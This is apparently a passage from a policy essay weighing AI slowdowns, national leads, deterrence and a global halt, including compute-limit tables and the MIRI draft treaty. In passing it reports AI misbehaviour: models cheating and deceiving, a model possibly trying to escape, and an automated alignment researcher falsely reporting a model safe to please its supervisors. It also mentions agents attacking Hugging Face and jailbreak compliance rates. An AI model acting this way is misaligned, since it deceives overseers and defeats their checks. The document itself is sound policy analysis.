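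Bostrom's preference for a late pause has a similar weakness. Rodriguez worries that rules which take effect only once a model shows dangerous capabilities come too late, because the model already exists and somebody could steal it, or it could try to escape. If most AI research has been automated by then, a company will also give up far more by stopping than it would today. A year of delay leads to the same number of deaths whenever it comes, so the best time to pause is when research reduces the risk fastest. That may well be late, but a plan to pause at the last moment fails if the pause cannot be carried out.

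### How better algorithms shorten a slowdown

People may not be able to delay AI development for as long as they should want to. A limit on computing power stops the leading developers, but a hidden project with fewer chips can still catch up through better algorithms.

How soon it does so depends on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith uses a halving time of 8 months, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14. In December 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated, with much uncertainty, that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the compute needed about every 4.6 months.

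| Compute needed halves every | Rival with 10% of the compute catches up in | Rival with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 4.6 months (sixfold a year) | 15 months | 31 months |

These figures assume that algorithms improve as quickly during a slowdown as before it. If a shortage of machines for experiments lengthened the halving time from 8 months to 16, the two rivals would need about 53 and 106 months. If AI systems that do research shortened it to 4 months, the rivals would need only about 13 and 27 months.

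Finding hidden chips extends the slowdown, though with diminishing returns. Cutting a hidden project from 10 to 1 percent of the leader's compute adds about 27 months at the 8-month rate. Inspectors would have to cut it to 0.1 percent to add another 27 months.

Stopping earlier has the same effect. The table shows when a rival would match the paused leader, which is dangerous only if the leader stopped at a dangerous level. Suppose a system that could cause a catastrophe would need ten times more effective compute than the leader's last model. A rival with 10 percent of the leader's compute would then need a hundredfold gain, which would take 53 months instead of 27 at 8 months per halving. Pausing just before the dangerous level, as Bostrom's model tends to favour, gives up this extra time.

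States could also lower the limit each year to keep up with better algorithms. To hold capability steady at the 8-month rate, they would have to cut the permitted compute by about 65 percent a year. After three years the limit would be about 4 percent of its original size, or less than half a percent at the sixfold rate. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller operations, which are easier to hide. The Chinese company DeepSeek already surprised people in early 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the compute.

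Carlsmith points to another problem, which remains even if the limits on compute work. If states cannot check whether others are still improving their algorithms, each will expect the others to continue and will secretly do the same. The race then continues in algorithms alone, which limits how long the agreement can protect anyone. Governments that foresee this might defect early or refuse to sign.

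Even so, he thinks the few years of delay that states could enforce would be the most valuable for safety research. Those who favour the three-year delay in the earlier example could get roughly what they want if inspectors kept hidden projects small. These methods could not come close to enforcing the delays of 10 years or more that slow safety research would justify.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

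A slowdown might also give researchers more time but nothing useful to study. Amodei made this objection to the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception or cheating, and he wrote that slowing down to work on their alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic had much the same worry in 2023 about confining research to weaker models. This concern favours moving ahead quickly and pausing at the end, as Bostrom suggests.

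Amodei now thinks the situation has changed. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, because they do cheat, deceive and attack computer systems. This answers the objection as it stood in 2023, but a critic could still say that today's models are bacteria compared with a superintelligence. People fear these same behaviours in stronger systems, which is a reason to study them now. But a remedy that works on today's models may not work on later ones.

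A slowdown could also let capabilities advance in stages. In Carlsmith's version, developers would study each generation of models until they could make a good case for building the next, so researchers would always have frontier models to study. Carlsmith reads the policy analyst Dean Ball as worrying that if people can learn about safety only by building AI, then restraint implies handing AI development to a single project. Carlsmith replies that aircraft makers keep experimenting and competing under a regulator, though he admits that this arrangement is hard to extend to rival states.

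Another hope is that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves, making a slowdown unnecessary. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research essential because human researchers are few and slow, but he argues that the amount of time the automated researchers have still matters. The same AI systems can also speed up the work that makes AI more capable.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of AI needs 500 researcher-years of safety work, 250 people are doing it, and a new generation arrives every year. They finish half the work in time. Now suppose AI makes both safety and capability research ten times faster. The safety team does the equivalent of 2,500 researcher-years of work a year, but a new generation arrives every 1.2 months. The team therefore completes 250 researcher-years before each one, which is still half of what is needed. If an agreement kept the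 interval at one year, the same team could do five times the work needed.

The example assumes that both kinds of research speed up equally, which is uncertain. Safety research might speed up more if the difficult part is reading and checking large amounts of model behaviour, or less if people still have to judge whether the results are right. Christiano warns that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. An automated alignment researcher with this habit might report that a model was safe because its supervisors rewarded that answer. People would need time to check such work, even if the AI produced it quickly.

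The case for a slowdown assumes that researchers can learn enough from each generation of AI to develop the next one safely. It will not persuade people who believe that alignment is very hard and that a sudden gain in capability will make earlier techniques obsolete. They think slowing down by stages only postpones the point at which evidence from earlier systems no longer applies.

### Using the time

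According to The Indian Express, Amodei wants companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, develop interpretability and test models for longer. Anthropic says that postponing its next model by at least six weeks let it move more staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures are the company's own and concern security more than alignment, but they suggest that even a few weeks can be useful, because companies in a race leave a lot of ordinary work undone.

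Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this approach relies too heavily on good operations. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he agrees that good operations solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build much more capable AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. An extra year of careful work would not help much if nobody had decided what evidence would justify stopping.

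Carlsmith thinks the time should first be used to make automated alignment researchers safe and effective, since they would then speed up all later work. An agreement therefore has to permit access to capable models and enough computing power to run many copies of them. A limit on all large-scale computing would stop the research it was meant to make time for.

States could also spend the time improving the agreement. The tools the letter's signatories want would make a second slowdown easier to start and harder to evade. If Christiano is right that people lack the means to slow down safely, this work cannot wait until alignment research is finished, because finishing that research may require those means.

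Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think alignment is too hard for even the best living researchers, would use a slowdown to make people more intelligent and have them solve it. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the methods and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a human brain. Copying human brains into software could produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Either plan would require an agreement to last much longer than states could enforce it by counting chips.

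Governments might also want time to prepare for other effects of AI, such as unemployment and concentrated power. Carlsmith is more cautious about slowing down for this reason, because it is hard to say when a society is ready. Concentrations of power can also grow during a slowdown, whereas technical knowledge rarely gets worse with time. A limit on training would also leave developers with spare chips and staff. Unless the agreement says otherwise, they could use these to sell more of their existing products or to look for better algorithms that would end the slowdown.

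## If alignment is moderately hard: keeping a lead instead of agreeing

Someone can accept most of the case for a slowdown and still not want a treaty. Suppose alignment is solvable with time and care, but rival governments would sign an agreement and then break it. The safest plan may then be for one careful country to get well ahead, slow down to do safety research while still in front, and then offer other countries terms that they are too far behind to refuse.

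Aschenbrenner (2024) gave an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but "solvable problem", and warned that things could easily go wrong while AI was rapidly improving itself. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after human-level AI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that the danger is greatest if neither democracies nor authoritarian states have a clear lead during this period, because each would drop its precautions for fear of the other. A "healthy lead" would leave democracies room for mistakes. If his timetable is right, a six-month lead would let them take 18 months to move from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, instead of the 12 that a tight race would force on them.

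### How Amodei's position moved

When Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies in 2024, he defended it on political grounds. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him as writing that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". He wanted democracies to be strong enough to protect themselves and to prevent human rights abuses elsewhere. Early in 2025, after DeepSeek's releases, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important" (quoted in ChinaTalk).

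In January 2026 Amodei added the condition that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. By May, safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for wanting a lead. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argued that firms in a close race would release models without prudent checks, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

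Amodei did not ask American companies to slow down until September. In November he still ruled out a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Zvi, he argued that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he backed three bills on chips. He had come to think the country should use its lead to be more careful, as well as protect it.

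The US government wants the lead but has not agreed to use it to slow development. In September 2026 Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China led, "nothing else would matter". Later that month the White House set up an incident hotline with China and endorsed outside evaluation of AI companies. Amodei welcomed both measures, but neither slows development.

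Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security mobilisation, but the government loosened export controls and approved commercial deals. Dubach also thinks research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

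### How long the lead is

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold American advantage in total computing power with a lead of one to two years.

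The gap between models is smaller than the gap in chips partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They train their models on the answers of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

Holding the lead therefore depends on policy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic claims that if the United States and its allies close the loopholes in export controls and stop distillation, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026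 and 2 percent in 2027.

Theft could still erase a lead that took years to build. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security framework in which only the highest level protects against top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. It reports that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 and thought the companies could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months.

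### Whether the leader really slows down

A leading country can delay its work by only the length of its lead before a rival catches up, even if it slows down instead of stopping. Suppose it is eight months ahead and works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed. The rival needs 16 months to catch up, and the leader does eight months' worth of work in that time, so the delay is eight months.

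The lead lasts longer if the rival depends on the leader. If slowing the leader to half speed also slowed the rival to three-quarters speed, the rival would need 32 months to catch up, and the leader would have gained 16 months for safety research. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, so the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

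How much of its lead a country loses depends on how it slows down. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or on automated research would use up a chunk of the lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. At Astral Codex Ten's rate, giving up half would set the company back about four to seven months, which is a small part of a two-year lead but most of a seven-month one.

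American companies could also finish their models as fast as before but wait longer to release them. Chinese companies would then have older models to learn from, so the lead might even grow. But capabilities would keep rising inside the American companies, so the delay would do little to prevent a loss of control during development.

American companies are also rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so none of them can use the whole national lead to slow down. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", but that is between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The country slows down only if its leading companies do so together. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that they can agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express.

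The plan also assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the test measured resistance to misuse, which is different from alignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents.

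### Offering terms

Under the terms Amodei described in June 2026, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and deny the equipment to adversaries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. China's government could hardly accept that condition without giving up much of its surveillance system.

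By September, Amodei had also proposed talks with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic expects such talks to go best when the United States has a large lead. The early response was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

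If rivals can't be trusted to keep a treaty, the coalition can't trust them to keep its terms either. It would need to supply something it could cut off if a country cheated, most obviously advanced chips. This would work only until the rival could make enough good chips itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects that to take ten years.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might negotiate, or it might try to destroy the advantage before it was complete. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that apply only within the coalition leave out many of the people at risk. The institute therefore wants a body with wider legitimacy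 to certify the most dangerous systems.

### Whether racing pays

Tegmark had already said in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the coalition strategy goes against American security interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a detailed case against racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They consider only national self-interest, and argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner.

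Aschenbrenner thought a lead of even months could be overwhelming, according to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because the advantage may depend on the size of the gap. If AI advances through many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals can also keep the gap small by stealing models or attacking data centres. Some people expect self-improving AI to open a huge gap anyway, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result, leaving no country with the advantage.

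Racing leaves less time for safety research and also makes that research less useful. Much of the research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and a country that would build or release the system anyway gains little from them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with scores, of which only the order matters. On the racers' view, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both sides race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the added danger, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not be decisive. Racing alone now scores the same as mutual restraint. But against a rival that races, a country still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, so it never does worse by racing.

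Their conclusion therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race. They argue that racing would convince the rival that it must race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly objects that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps create one.

This critique is stronger against Aschenbrenner than against Amodei's position in late 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing country as one that refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its competitors. Amodei now wants to slow competitors without ruling out a slowdown at home. He still has to answer Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about whether anyone can hold a large lead.

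### When the problem outlasts the lead

A lead of seven months is enough if the remaining safety work takes four months, but not if it takes two years. At the easier end of moderate difficulty, the work could take a few months. At the harder end, researchers would have to learn from each experiment on a dangerous system before starting the next, which would probably take years.

Nobody knows which of these is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a 30 percent chance that the work takes less than seven months, a 30 percent chance that it takes between seven months and two years, and a 40 percent chance that it takes longer. The present lead, as ChinaTalk estimates it, would be enough in 30 percent of cases, and the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for would be enough in 60 percent. In the other 40 percent, the leader would run out of time and have to choose between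 building a system it could not show to be safe and letting a rival build one first.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI cannot be built safely. If it stopped alone, its competitors would carry on. A government that stopped alone could still seek an agreement, but it would have less to offer than it had while ahead. This is a reason to negotiate while the lead is intact, and Amodei says the steps of his plan need not come strictly in order.

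Harder alignment also weakens the case for racing against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be substantially worse than domination by an adversary. If racing makes extinction likely enough, a mutual race is worse for a country than holding back alone, so it should not race even if its rival will.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent a race without a treaty or a winner. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major state threatens to disable any rival project that aims at superintelligence. States would start with covert sabotage, then move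 to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each state would expect its rivals to wreck such a project, so none would build one.

This balance may not be stable. AI companies might use their own systems to repair software flaws and guard their buildings so well that covert sabotage and cyberattacks failed. States could then threaten rivals only with missile strikes. The security that protects a lead from theft would therefore make deterrence more dangerous. A government might also fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there.

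Deterrence also works only if each government believes that its rivals consider advanced AI dangerous or decisive enough to attack over. Like a limit on computing power, it would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, since racing could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. They think it deserves particular consideration if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance appears imminent.

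The case for deterrence depends less on alignment difficulty than the case for keeping a lead does. As with preventive war, a state can have a reason to threaten a rival whether it fears a superintelligence that obeys the rival or one that nobody controls. Only someone who thinks alignment is easy and doubts that any lead in AI could be decisive would have no reason to make the threat.

The difficulty of alignment affects how well the threat works, because a government that expected to control its superintelligence would have much more reason to hide the project or defend it heavily. The time gained is also most useful for safety research when alignment is moderately hard.

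Several years of deterrence might even make alignment harder. Each state would want AI systems that could defeat its adversaries, and training for this might encourage the systems to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much difference this would make, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

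## If alignment is very hard: the case for a global halt

A slowdown helps only if researchers can use the extra time to learn how to build the next system safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody is close to learning this. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

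Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned this view into a draft treaty in November 2025. They summarize the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Automated training sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine what a model does, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal or be certain why it acted as it did. Developers still cannot stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, and Scher and colleagues expect far harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

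Pope and Belrose draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because training can adjust all of them without anyone understanding them. The two sides disagree about whether a system trained this way would keep its aims once it became much more capable than its trainers.

If alignment is too hard for any developer to solve in time, then nobody can win the race, and stopping some developers would only change who caused the catastrophe and when. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

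### Limits on training and chips

The draft would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work. The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
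| New model, below 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Further training of a model that already exists, above 10²³ operations | Ban |

The top limit is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A low limit also gives other states more time to react if someone cheats. *AI breakout time* argues that the last steps towards dangerous AI will be the fastest, because each model helps to develop the next. A cheater who starts from a higher level would therefore have less progress left to make and better models to help make it.

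To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place or on one network would have to keep them in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the level of computation where monitoring begins and two years to reach the banned level, while 100,000 would reach the banned level in under three hours.

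Large sites are also the easiest to locate. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the first register would be incomplete unless both governments worked hard to track down those chips.

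Owners could keep their chips and use them for inference, or running finished models. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was training a new model. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats such a shutdown as a last resort, since it would destroy the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more costly.

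The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate AI development, an agreement would have to control inference too. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast suggests that models have reached that point, or nearly have. A state that adopted the draft now would also have to check what people were asking existing models to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan all model inputs and outputs for prohibited research. Inference needs relatively few chips, so the scan would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

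### The ban on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time, as they would in a slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is about the rate Carlsmith uses. After ten years at that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 chip could perform in about five hours. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement at once.

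The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips and on methods for spreading training over many small sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have already used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

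Scher and colleagues argue that states could police AI research, even though ideas are hard to police, because few people have the necessary skills. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. States could interview these people, track where they work, put auditors into high-risk organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a more intrusive method, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies with read-only access to messages, work logs and code.

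These measures would probably work on known laboratories, but they would open those laboratories to a rival state. They would work much less well on secret ones. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed. Even so, a ban would take away their funding, publications and most of their colleagues. It would probably slow algorithmic research considerably but not stop it.

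A government that tracks researchers and controls all large computers could abuse both powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose joint control by several states, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. But their comparison assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which people who think alignment is very hard do not expect anyone to build. On that view, the choice is between some risk of tyranny and near-certain extinction, which is a stronger argument for the halt. The comparison with ten powerful owners matters more to readers who think alignment may be feasible, and they could use audits and divided authority, which are lighter remedies than a halt.

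### Enforcement against a state that cheats

If a state broke the rules, others would begin with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. That member would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The proposal cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents.

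Inspections are weaker because the Executive Council must first agree to them by consensus. A country would then have 24 hours to open a suspected site, but the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Protective Actions don't need the Council's consent, because it reviews them only afterwards. Between these two states, which matter most, the draft therefore relies on their own spies and the threat of sabotage, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed without a treaty. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be far more dangerous than bombing Iran's centrifuges.

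Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and credits American protection of its allies, more than the treaty, with preventing further spread. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty didn't stop every country, and conclude that their own agreement must be stricter because even one superintelligence would be too many. A better answer is that those four countries wanted a weapon they could control. A government convinced that nobody can control superintelligence has no comparable reason to build one. The halt would be much easier to enforce if leaders shared this belief with Yudkowsky and Soares, and very hard to enforce against leaders who rejected it.

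### A pause built into the chips

The draft lets factories go on making chips that can train models and relies on inspectors to watch how people use them. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" that would depend less on inspectors. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

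Running a model uses fixed numbers, called weights, to process data, while training repeatedly works out how to change those weights and rewrites them, which takes operations that an inference-only chip restricts. Manufacturers could also design the chips to run only models that had passed safety standards. One way is to build an approved model's structure and weights into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one tied to a model that will soon be out of date. Fithian, Holliday and a co-author argue in Mint that these chips would become more attractive once new frontier models stopped appearing.

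The plan relies on the chipmaking bottleneck that Carlsmith points to. Each of ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on a single German firm for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also finds that states could halt chip production, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

Existing chips are the main difficulty. Owners would phase them out as inference-only chips became available, but new AI hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old. Until the old chips were replaced, states would have to find and inspect them, as they would under the draft treaty. Fithian expects tax records to help, since a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will normally declare them to reduce its taxes.

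Anthropic was less confident in June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes the company as writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Fithian replies that the ease of hiding a run depends on its size. He says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, and he estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, that run used at least a thousand times as many operations as the institute's draft would allow.

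Both claims can therefore be true. A state could hardly hide an attempt to train a model beyond today's frontier, but it could much more easily hide a run near the draft's limit. The hardwired pause would allow existing models and is meant to prevent much larger ones, whereas the draft would restrict runs a thousand times smaller, which takes far more inspection.

That makes the hardwired pause easier to enforce but less reassuring to someone who thinks alignment is very hard. Today's most capable models would keep running, and companies could use them to search for better algorithms unless the safety standards excluded models that are good at AI research. Experiments would be slower without training chips, but better algorithms would still gradually reduce the hardware needed to violate the pause.

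### How a halt would end

Advocates of a halt disagree about when it should start and what should end it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, a co-author of *A Narrow Path*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition that would last until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. Fithian and Holliday consider a future in which both the United States and China have come to want a pause.

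| Proposal | Start | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | In stages, as political will grows | No fixed end, possibly decades | Years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse |
| *A Narrow Path* | Now | 20 years | The end of the period |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Now | No fixed end | Scientific consensus and public support |
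| Hardwired pause | When both powers want it and can check on each other | About 10 years, perhaps more | Training so cheap that states can no longer detect cheating |

Ten years is roughly how long Fithian and Holliday think states could keep a pause going, whereas Scher and colleagues give the conditions under which it would be safe to end one. They admit that the agreement may fail before those conditions are met. If it began to fail, leaders would have to weigh the risk that a secret project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

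Critics who prefer controlled development say the draft has no workable exit. The Executive Council would judge whether the conditions for ending the halt had been met, and since it decides by consensus, either China or the United States could keep the halt in place. A country that was behind when the halt began might want to do so. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would also remain a target for Protective Actions, so in practice it could not leave in order to resume development.

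The conditions also fit badly with the reason for the halt. At level 8 of Martin's scale, methods that have worked on every weaker system fail on the first superintelligent one. Alignment research during a halt would all concern weaker systems, so people who think alignment is at level 8 should not accept even years of success as proof. They would need a theory that explained why a method would also work on a superintelligent system, and nobody can say when researchers will have one.

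Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to later leaders, who will know more, and provide for a review conference every three years. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands exact criteria today. They do not intend a permanent ban, since the last of their plan's six stages is building superintelligence safely. But if the technical body began approving larger training runs based on good safety cases, the halt would become the kind of staged slowdown that Carlsmith describes. The two camps would still differ in how much evidence they require before each step.

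The draft deals better with the fear that AI will leap ahead when a halt ends. Belrose's warning about cheaper hardware assumes that chips keep improving, but the draft bans research into better AI chips and lets the Council cap chip production.

Another criticism is that a decades-long halt is unnecessary because AI systems could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also have to be able to trust these systems, or at least get honest work out of ones they did not trust. The trade-off between capability and safety is serious if alignment needs a theoretical breakthrough that only a very capable system could make, but much less so if the work is mostly a matter of running many experiments that today's models can already help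 with.

The draft does not forbid using existing models for that work, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. They argue that states should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how long alignment will take. This argument does not show that the halt will have to last for decades.

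### How sure a government has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that current methods would end in extinction, but Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance should be enough to justify a halt. They point out that states already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Whether a 10 percent risk is enough to justify a global halt depends on the alternatives. If a government sees a 10 percent risk because alignment might be moderately hard, a slowdown could remove most of it. The case for a halt must then rest on the chance that alignment is very hard.

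The figures from the earlier worked example give an idea of how large that chance must be. They were invented, and put the risk of catastrophe under a working slowdown at 2 percent if alignment is easy, 10 percent if it is moderate and 70 percent if it is very hard. Under racing, the risks were 2, 30 and 95 percent. Suppose that a halt prevents catastrophe while it holds but leads back to a race if it breaks down. Suppose also that it does some harm of its own, through tyranny, war or lost benefits, which the table counts as extra points of catastrophe risk. If a government divides the rest of its belief equally between easy and moderate alignment, it should prefer the halt to the slowdown above these probabilities:

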